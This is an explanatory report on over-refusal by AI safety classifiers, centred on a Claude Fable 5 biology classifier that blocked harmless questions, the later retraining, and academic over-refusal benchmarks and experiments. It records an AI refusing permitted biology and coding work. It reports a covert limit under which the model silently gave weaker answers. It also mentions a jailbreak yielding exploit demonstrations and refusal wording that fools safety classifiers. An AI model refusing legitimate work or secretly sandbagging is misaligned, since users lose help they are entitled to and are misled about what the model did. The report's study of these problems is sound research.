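| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

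Astra let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. The test doesn't separate the monitor's blocks from the model's own refusals, so either a lower threshold or a more cautious model could alone produce this pattern.

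## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier: a broad block narrowed after launch (2026)

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. It knew that many of those questions were harmless. Two months later, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. This is a rare public example of the retraining loop in a widely used product, but the 85% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic had deliberately built much of the over-refusal into the launch version.

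| Date (2026) | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches, and almost all biology questions fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model after the US government imposes export controls |
| July 1 | The model returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August 6 | A retrained biology classifier allows more everyday questions |
| September | Fable 5.1 launches with narrower cybersecurity blocks |
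| November | Fable 5.2 launches, still with safeguards on biology and cybersecurity |

### What the launch version blocked

According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. The rate in one subject can still be very high when the average is low, as happened with the chemists in 2025.

An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a better idea of what people asking about biology experienced. The testers took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the broad academic test that Sharma and colleagues had also used. They gave all 120 questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus answered every one.

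| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how muscles recover after hard exercise. In 2025, Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers blocked only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions. The samples are small, and a gap like the one between high-school biology and virology would occur by chance about one time in ten. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely unless the classifier blocked most questions of that kind. The overall rate of 36% is not very informative, since it depends on how many of the eight subjects the testers took from the life sciences.

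The blocks also affected work that wasn't really about biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) described asking Fable 5 on launch day to help translate salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA data, from C++ into Rust. He had already converted other programs from his genomics lab with help from older Claude models. Fable 5's safeguards immediately flagged his detailed plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He doesn't report which classifier was responsible, but a plan for an RNA tool is full of biological terms even when the task is ordinary programming.

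The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* collected complaints about other innocuous prompts being blocked. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the company had made the safeguards too stringent. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Why Anthropic accepted the false positives

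Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the new models could do more scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They had not been trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

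Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad classifier was to delay the model for weeks or months while it developed a more precise one. This argument is fairly strong, because programmers and lawyers got the new model earlier and biologists could keep using the older one. It is weaker for people like Patro, whose programming requests the safeguards blocked along with the biology.

The broad block was an extreme case of the safety margin described earlier. If biology requests were ranked from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between, the margin would be a band on the benign side of the boundary. Anthropic blocks that band too, so the classifier will still flag a dual-use request that looks slightly safer than it is.

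A simple calculation shows why the band can be so wide. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If answering a harmful request would be a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A fallback lowers *C*, because the user still gets an answer, and so justifies an even wider margin. The disagreement is mostly about *H*, which should include only the harm that Fable 5 would add beyond what an attacker could do with other models and published research. That is difficult to estimate. Users also bear the burden of wrong blocks, while Anthropic decides how much weight to give it.

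The wide margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker only a little past the classifier, where the blocked material is probably harmless.

That margin works only if people don't treat a breach of it as an emergency. The June export controls followed the Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak that made Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work that fell within the margin, and found that even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. It still responded with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. The wide margin may have kept the jailbreak from reaching anything dangerous, but it didn't prevent the suspension or the extra blocks on programmers' requests.

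### What happens when a request falls back

When Anthropic's apps reroute a blocked request, the answer appears in the same conversation, with a notice about the switch. Biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one Anthropic used at launch, and cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the original request may then trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

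The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's stored memories of earlier conversations. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block even when the user types only "hello". This matters most for agents, which may read hundreds of files in one task. If each file had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a false positive, an agent that read 500 files would have a 39% chance of at least one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

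A block on an everyday question may do little harm if Opus answers instead. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Blocks can do more damage when software calls the model automatically. In the outside test, each block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus, and the testers warned that a single error could halt a larger job with several agents.

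Fallbacks also make the model harder to evaluate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Anyone who didn't would have credited Fable 5 with Opus's answers.

Anthropic also charges some users for biology requests that its classifiers block before Fable 5 has written anything, including harmless requests blocked by mistake, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic says it charges for blocked biology requests because this makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and because biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It hasn't published those rates.

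### Keeping users' requests for 30 days

Reviewers can judge a blocked request only if the developer has kept its text. From launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. The rule applied even to business customers whose contracts normally let them avoid having their traffic stored.

Anthropic said it retained requests mainly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, but also to identify and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, to log every time an employee read it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These terms seem to allow training a safety classifier on the retained requests, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it did so for the August update.

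The rule was a burden for companies with confidential data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the 30-day window also matched a White House framework for sharing new models with the government before release. In Forrester's view, this brought safety monitoring close to being potentially visible to the government.

Anthropic has since offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated monitoring can still check the data there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic also said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the model with no data retention until the new system was ready. This is better for privacy but may slow retraining, since Anthropic would learn about many of these customers' false positives only if they reported them.

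### Limits that users could not see

User reports are the other main source of evidence. Anthropic's apps have a "Send feedback" option for wrongly blocked requests, and the company says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Users can report only the false positives they notice, and at launch one of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to them.

It covered requests to help develop advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. When it detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but it was deliberately less effective and did not tell the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean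 Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

An invisible limit makes over-refusal harder to measure than a visible block does. At 0.03%, the safeguard would affect about 300 requests in a million. If a third of them were harmless, about 100 harmless requests would get poor answers. The people who sent them wouldn't know to complain about a classifier and would probably blame the model or their own instructions. An outside test like the one with MMLU questions would also miss these cases, because it counted only refusals.

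One security argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block lets attackers see which wording failed and keep trying until something works. That argument applies equally to biological weapons, where Anthropic showed users every fallback. For AI development, its stated concern was that the work would speed up competitors already willing to break its terms of service, which is a much less obvious reason to mislead an honest user.

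Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day, apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly, like those in the other categories. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic has kept the category, which now covers a narrow set of tasks such as designing AI chips.

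### The August update, step by step

Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and about five weeks from July 1 when Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company describes five steps:

1. It rewrote the constitution and described benign uses in detail. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical tasks.
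2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised constitution.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

These steps closely match the retraining loop, and the announcement describes them in more detail than Sharma and colleagues did. But it doesn't explain how Anthropic chose which uses to add, whether from user reports, retained traffic or the experts' suggestions, and it describes only one round.

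Raising the threshold would probably not have been enough. If the launch version had been a good weapons detector with a very low threshold, it should have blocked virology more often than high-school biology. The outside test found no sign of that, and almost no blocks beyond the life sciences and chemistry. This suggests the classifier had learned to flag the whole subject. Questions about giraffes and viruses may then have had similar scores, in which case no threshold could have separated them. The classifier had to learn distinctions within biology from the new harmless examples.

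Anthropic similarly says the classifier "has become better at discerning subtle differences" between benign and dual-use requests, and also shows the boundary of what it blocks moving towards the harmful end. The update therefore combined better separation with a narrower margin, but Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how much each contributed.

### What the 85% measures

Biology-related fallbacks fell by 85% in Anthropic's testing, but fallbacks include correct blocks as well as false positives. If the launch version produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 of them on harmless requests, an 85% fall would leave 150. We couldn't tell from the percentage alone how many of those 150 were on harmless requests.

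| | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Retrained, with no new misses | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Retrained, with 40 new misses | 60 | 90 | 150 |

In the second row, false positives fell by 94% with no increase in missed requests. In the third, they fell by 90%, but the classifier began to miss 40% of the requests it should block. Anthropic's announcement would be the same in either case. Its check that the classifier still "generally" triggers makes the third row less likely, but without published miss rates, outsiders can't rule out a smaller increase in misses.

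In September, Anthropic described the same improvement differently, saying the safeguards fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. That would be a fall in the false-positive rate for one kind of question. If only those false positives fell by 85% and other biology blocks stayed the same, total biology fallbacks would fall by less. The two statements can both be accurate if nearly all the fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions, which is plausible given how much the classifier blocked. Otherwise, one of them is loosely worded.

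The effect on all fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity and other subjects, reportedly varied a lot between products. The figures in the middle column below come from second-hand reports of a footnote to the August announcement. Dividing each by 85% gives a rough estimate of how many of that product's fallbacks had involved biology.

| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Estimated share that had involved biology |
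|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat service | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, an agent for office work | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The estimates assume that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product and that other fallbacks didn't change. On those assumptions, biology caused most of the fallbacks for people using the chat service, who ask about symptoms and homework. Programmers run into the cybersecurity classifier far more often, so the update removed only a small share of their fallbacks. Anthropic had made the cybersecurity classifier stricter in July.

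### The biology that stayed blocked

The retrained classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. These blocks are deliberate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A request about either kind of work could come from a drug company or from someone planning an attack, and the wording may not show which.

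The case for these blocks depends on how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports mixed evidence. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant-disease specialists from those of teams without them, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much it helped.

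Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept its existing biology safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique from people concerned about safety, objected that the judgement relied largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of it. Independent testing would help with this objection and with biologists' complaint that the company blocks too much.

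Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. A separate Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. Verification can remove false positives that retraining can't, because it adds information that isn't in the request. But it leaves many people out. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations had access, so biologists elsewhere still had to use Opus. The life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government.

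### Fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives. Later in the same announcement, it described the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. As with biology, an intervention may be a correct block, so fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer false positives.

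Part of the drop came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked on purpose because both attackers and defenders do it. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 60% this accounts for. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to Opus.

The 60% fall is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had raised interventions by half, a 60% fall from its level would be only a 40% fall from the level at launch. In the system card, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but gives no percentage. It adds that they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

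The system card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The wider margin can cover a broader band of requests and still block fewer ordinary ones, because allowing vulnerability searches moves the start of the margin further towards the harmful end.

Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Because they are the same model, differences between their test scores give a rough idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the company attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The 5.1 models had a larger gap on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. These gaps include deliberate blocks as well as mistaken ones. They can also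 understate how often the safeguards intervene, because in most of the 5.1 tests an Opus model took over the blocked tasks and could still complete some of them.

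## Controlled experiments on training with harmless look-alikes

Anthropic and OpenAI changed several things at once when they retrained their classifiers, so their results can't show how much the harmless examples contributed. Academic researchers can train the same small model several times and change little except the data. But most of their experiments train an answering model to refuse requests, not a separate classifier to flag them. The same examples may affect the two differently, because an answering model learns refusal as one of many kinds of text it writes, while a classifier learns a single label and its developer can adjust the threshold afterwards.

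### Three collections of harmless look-alikes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. There are 25 for each of ten types of resemblance, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violence in video games. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. These prevent a model from getting a perfect score by answering everything. Two people judged every answer and agreed at least about 94% of the time. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

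Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *OR-Bench*. They used a language model with few safety restrictions to generate harmful prompts and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The 80,000 prompts that passed cover ten categories. A "hard" subset contains 1,319 prompts that at least three large or recent models refused.

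In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories through a contest between models. One model wrote prompts that sounded dangerous, a second tried to tell whether they were, and a third made the final decision. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it. People then checked the 1,100 test prompts, but not the roughly 15,000 meant for training.

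The refusal rate depends largely on how researchers choose the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on each collection, the average refusal rate was 12.1% on XSTest, 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.5% on FalseReject, which contains only prompts that some model had already refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise found far more refusals among prompts chosen because they lay close to a model's boundary between answering and refusing. Researchers can use such tests to compare a model with its retrained version, but not to estimate how often ordinary users get refused.

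### Safer models usually refuse more harmless prompts

Cui and colleagues tested 32 answering models. Those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two refusal rates put the models in the same order). Versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. Refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 57% in the first version to 13% in the last, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo and many more of the harmful ones, so developers can avoid at least part of the trade-off.

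Mislabelled prompts may account for some of the correlation. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. From this, Cui and colleagues estimated that up to 1.8% of the accepted prompts were harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset. Models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so choosing prompts by refusal would concentrate the mislabelled ones in the hard subset. If a fifth of the mislabelled prompts were there, they would make up more than a fifth of the subset, and a cautious model would be right to refuse them. GPT-4o refused only 6.7% of the hard subset, which suggests that the true share is smaller. But GPT-4o may share the mistakes of the closely related GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of the three voters.

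### Why the two kinds of refusal rise together

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small answering models on a mix of 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful requests and the harmless look-alikes.

Their explanation starts from how one training example affects another prompt. If the model trains on refusing prompt *x*, its tendency to refuse a different prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to

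K(*x′*, *x*) = ∇*z*(*x′*) ∇*z*(*x*)ᵀ

Here *z* is the model's scores for the first token of its answer, and ∇*z* is how those scores would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. When K is large, the same weights control the answers to both prompts, so training the model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues looked only at the first token because it largely determines whether the answer is a refusal. In a sample of 25 prompts of each kind, K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high at the start of safety training and stayed high throughout.

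They therefore added a stage before safety training to reduce this similarity. It uses contrastive learning on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones to adjust the model's internal representations at a middle layer. The training pulls representations of the same kind of prompt together and pushes the two kinds apart, most strongly where they are most alike. The model doesn't learn answers to the prompts in this stage. Ordinary safety training follows. For comparison, the researchers also tried a simpler method, adding XSTest's harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the safety training data.

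| Model and measure | Safety training only | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: the same | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B: the same | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: harmful requests handled safely | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: the same | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B: the same | 93% | 91% | 91% |

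Adding look-alikes to the data clearly helped only one of the three models, while the contrastive stage helped all three and reduced safety little or not at all. The comparison somewhat favours the contrastive stage, which also used 500 harmful prompts that the other versions weren't trained on. Adding look-alikes may also have failed because there were too few of them, 250 against 1,000 refusals. Even on XSTest, the source of those look-alikes, the Llama model refused 16%, down from 21%.

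The contrastive stage lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a test of elementary science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judging model chose its general answers slightly less often. A separate classifier wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to answer questions. It might still benefit from the same method, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Matching harmless examples to the harmful ones

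Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests, and used those same parts to reduce it. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". This gave them 248 harmless examples. They trained answering models on harmful requests with refusals, plus either these examples or about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The results below are for a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little.

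| Share refused | Before safety training | 22,000 ordinary examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests | 14% | 99% | 92% |

The matched examples did far better with about one-ninetieth of the data. Refusals of ordinary chat still quadrupled, although Xue and colleagues say their method brings refusals below the starting level.

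The baseline model was unusually weak, though, since it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues also combined refusals with about 20,000 Alpaca examples, and their Llama model refused 41% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.9% in this experiment. The two teams started from different versions of Llama 3 and may have weighted refusals differently in training. Matched examples will probably help less when ordinary examples already work reasonably well.

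Another comparison gives better evidence that similarity to the harmful requests itself matters. Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched examples to resemble those requests less and less. Refusals of ordinary chat rose from 21% with the closest examples to 55% and then 60%. The share of harmful requests that got an answer fell from 8% to between 3% and 4%, so the closest examples also weakened safety the most. Anthropic had a similar problem when harmless examples were too close to the subjects its classifiers block.

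### Mining examples from the model's own behaviour

The retraining loop depends on finding the current version's mistakes. The closest public experiment is *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), which again trained answering models, two small Llama models. The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts written in the style of known attacks, had the model answer each one 64 times, and judged the answers with three safety classifiers. About half of the prompts produced both harmful and safe answers. The researchers ranked these prompts by how often the model had failed and trained it on its own safe answers to the hardest half.

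The researchers also collected prompts that put a harmless request inside the role-play and hypothetical framing of an attack. The model trained on its own helpful answers to these prompts. In the mixed versions, the two kinds of prompt alternate. The table gives the results for the larger model.

| Training data | Attacks that succeeded | Attack-style harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
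|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Adding the look-alikes undid more than half of the increase in refusals but removed about a third of the protection against attacks. Compared with training on a random half of the harmful prompts, training on the hardest ones protected better, but the model refused many more attack-style harmless prompts.

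The experiment shows that adding look-alikes helped, but not that they helped more than other harmless data would have, because no version mixed the harmful prompts with an equal number of plain harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that plain prompts wouldn't teach the model to distinguish the style of an attack from a harmful request, which is plausible given what Xue and colleagues found.

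The experiment also leaves out the most important part of the retraining loop, the search for false refusals. The researchers searched for the model's misses instead. They kept a harmless prompt only if the model answered it at least once in four tries, because they needed a helpful answer to train on. That rule discarded the roughly 9% of harmless prompts that the model refused every time, which are the main targets of a retraining loop. Another model or a person could have written the missing answers. Mining over-refusals should be easier for a separate classifier, which learns from labels and doesn't need answers.

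### Results for separate classifiers

WildGuard, released in 2024, was an early safety classifier trained on look-alikes of this kind. Its training set, WildGuardMix, contains attack-style prompts with harmless content alongside real attacks and ordinary requests. WildGuard had the best XSTest score in the comparison of classifiers described earlier, but we can't tell from the score which part of the training data produced it.

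*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a newer classifier also trained on WildGuardMix. It was built to imitate a slower classifier that writes out the best case for a prompt being harmless, then the best case for it being harmful, and then compares the two. LR-Guard replaces the written text with 32 special tokens added to the prompt, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison. It processes them all in a single pass, which makes it about 19 times as fast as the slower classifier on single requests.

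LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts (ten) and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones (nine). The slower classifier wrongly flagged twelve and missed six. A slightly higher threshold could explain the difference as easily as a better ability to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

Islam and colleagues also trained LR-Guard separately on three datasets, using the same method. The comparison shows how much the training data matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless examples. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

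| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 16.5% / 9.7% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 4.4% / 13.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% / 6.0% | 6.1% / 13.4% | 5.3% / 9.4% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% / 27.8% | 6.6% / 37.4% | 1.4% / 14.6% |

The version that did so well on XSTest wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0. Part of this gap must come from the labels, because the datasets' creators defined "harmful" differently. A company that chose this classifier for its XSTest result could still find that it blocks much of what the company's policy allows.

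The best direct public evidence that targeted harmless data helps a separate classifier still comes from Jigsaw's 2018 experiment with identity terms and Anthropic's tests of removing harmless categories.

### When harmless examples teach a new shortcut

A classifier can learn surface features particular to harmless training examples instead of how their meaning differs from that of harmful ones. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusal is such a feature in the data for classifiers that judge a model's answers. Developers usually collect harmless answers to harmful prompts from models with safety training, which mostly refuse, and harmful answers from models without it, which don't. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless".

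A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat any answer that contains refusal wording as safe, whatever else the answer contains. Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers on harmful answers that also included refusal wording. On one test set, putting this wording at the start of the answer changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the harmful answers, while unrelated sentences did so for fewer than 1%. WildGuard's highest rate across two test sets and three positions in the answer was 59%. In most comparisons, smaller classifiers were more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

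This is the same statistical problem that made Jigsaw's classifier flag the word "gay", but it produces misses instead of false positives. The remedy is similar. The developers of the AEGIS2.0 dataset added 5,200 more varied synthetic safe answers, including some that explain the danger or suggest an alternative. In the test where WildGuard's rate was 38%, two classifiers trained on AEGIS2.0 data changed their verdicts for only 5% to 6% of harmful answers, little more than they did with unrelated sentences. They also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the data may not fully explain the difference. For classifiers already in use, Feng and colleagues found that suppressing a few internal components, without retraining, cut the average rate in the same test from 16% to 3% across seven classifiers.

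Stock refusal phrases cause a different problem in models that answer questions. *Refuse without Refusal* split the refusals in safety training data into the standard apology and the reason for refusing. Models trained on the reasons alone wrongly refused fewer requests and were about as safe. The standard phrase seems to make a model more likely to refuse because of a word like "shoot", regardless of the rest of the question.

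Harmless look-alikes could introduce shortcuts in the same way. If a language model often makes a request harmless by adding "legally and securely", as in the filing-cabinet example, a classifier could learn to treat those words as a sign that a request is harmless. Cui and colleagues noticed this pattern and instructed their model to avoid words such as "legal" and "safe", yet some of the finished prompts still contain the phrase "legal and authorized". A developer can check for the problem by comparing how often such words appear in the harmless and harmful examples.

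### From test scores to real users

A model can improve on an over-refusal test mainly because its training data resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues trained answering models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. For Llama-3-8B, unhelpful refusals on FalseReject's own test fell from 43% to 1%. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, they fell only from 55% to 35%. The second result is still a gain, but someone who saw only the first would think the problem had almost disappeared.

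The scoring also helped. FalseReject's training answers all describe a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answer the safe one and warn about the other. The test counts such partial answers as successes, so a model can score well by adopting the format. The format also affects safety. Models trained only on general reasoning examples answered most harmful requests, and a version of Llama-3-8B handled just 17% of one harmful set safely. When FalseReject's reasoning examples were added, it handled the whole set safely, even though FalseReject's prompts are meant to be harmless. This is probably because the answers include warnings. A classifier trained on the same prompts without those warnings, with only the label "harmless", might become more permissive.

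Labels are another difficulty because they reflect the judgement of whoever labelled the prompts, often other language models, rather than the policy of the system under test. For example, OR-Bench labels as harmless a prompt asking for ways of "safely and legally bringing prohibited items to a secure area" for a demonstration, which an airport's chatbot might reasonably refuse. A developer who trains on these prompts without checking them against its own policy could teach its classifier to miss things it should block.

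Most of the tests also consist of single short prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of 340 harmless single prompts, but its average compliance in longer conversations was not much above 60%. Those conversations followed 30 scenarios, such as a fantasy game or an ethics course, with 20 prompts each. Many of the prompts were harmless only within their scenario, which the researchers described to the model only on the first turn. After that, the model's input was the new prompt and up to four of its own previous answers, so by the later turns the input may no longer have shown that the prompt was part of a game. Some of the refusals were probably reasonable given that input. A classifier that screens each message without the rest of the conversation would have the same problem, and training it on harmless single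 prompts would do little to help.

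## Social platforms: wrongful removals, appeals and the EU's reporting rules

The largest social platforms publish estimates of how often their moderation systems make mistakes on live traffic. Meta's automated systems and human reviewers remove fewer than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produce on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. A wrongful removal is equivalent to an over-refusal because the platform's own rules allowed the post.

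### Meta decides to remove less

In January 2025, Meta said it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes Meta's actions against large spam attacks.

Most of the changes that followed reduced Meta's removals without improving its classifiers. Meta kept searching for illegal and high-severity content but relied more on user reports for less serious violations. It audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. It also raised its thresholds for removing content and began to require several layers of review for some removals.

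Meta tried to improve some of the other classifiers by giving them additional signals. That work and the work on the systems it had turned off may have involved retraining, but Meta's reports don't mention training a classifier on posts it had wrongly removed. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the retraining loop and better evidence about what a platform gains and loses by removing less.

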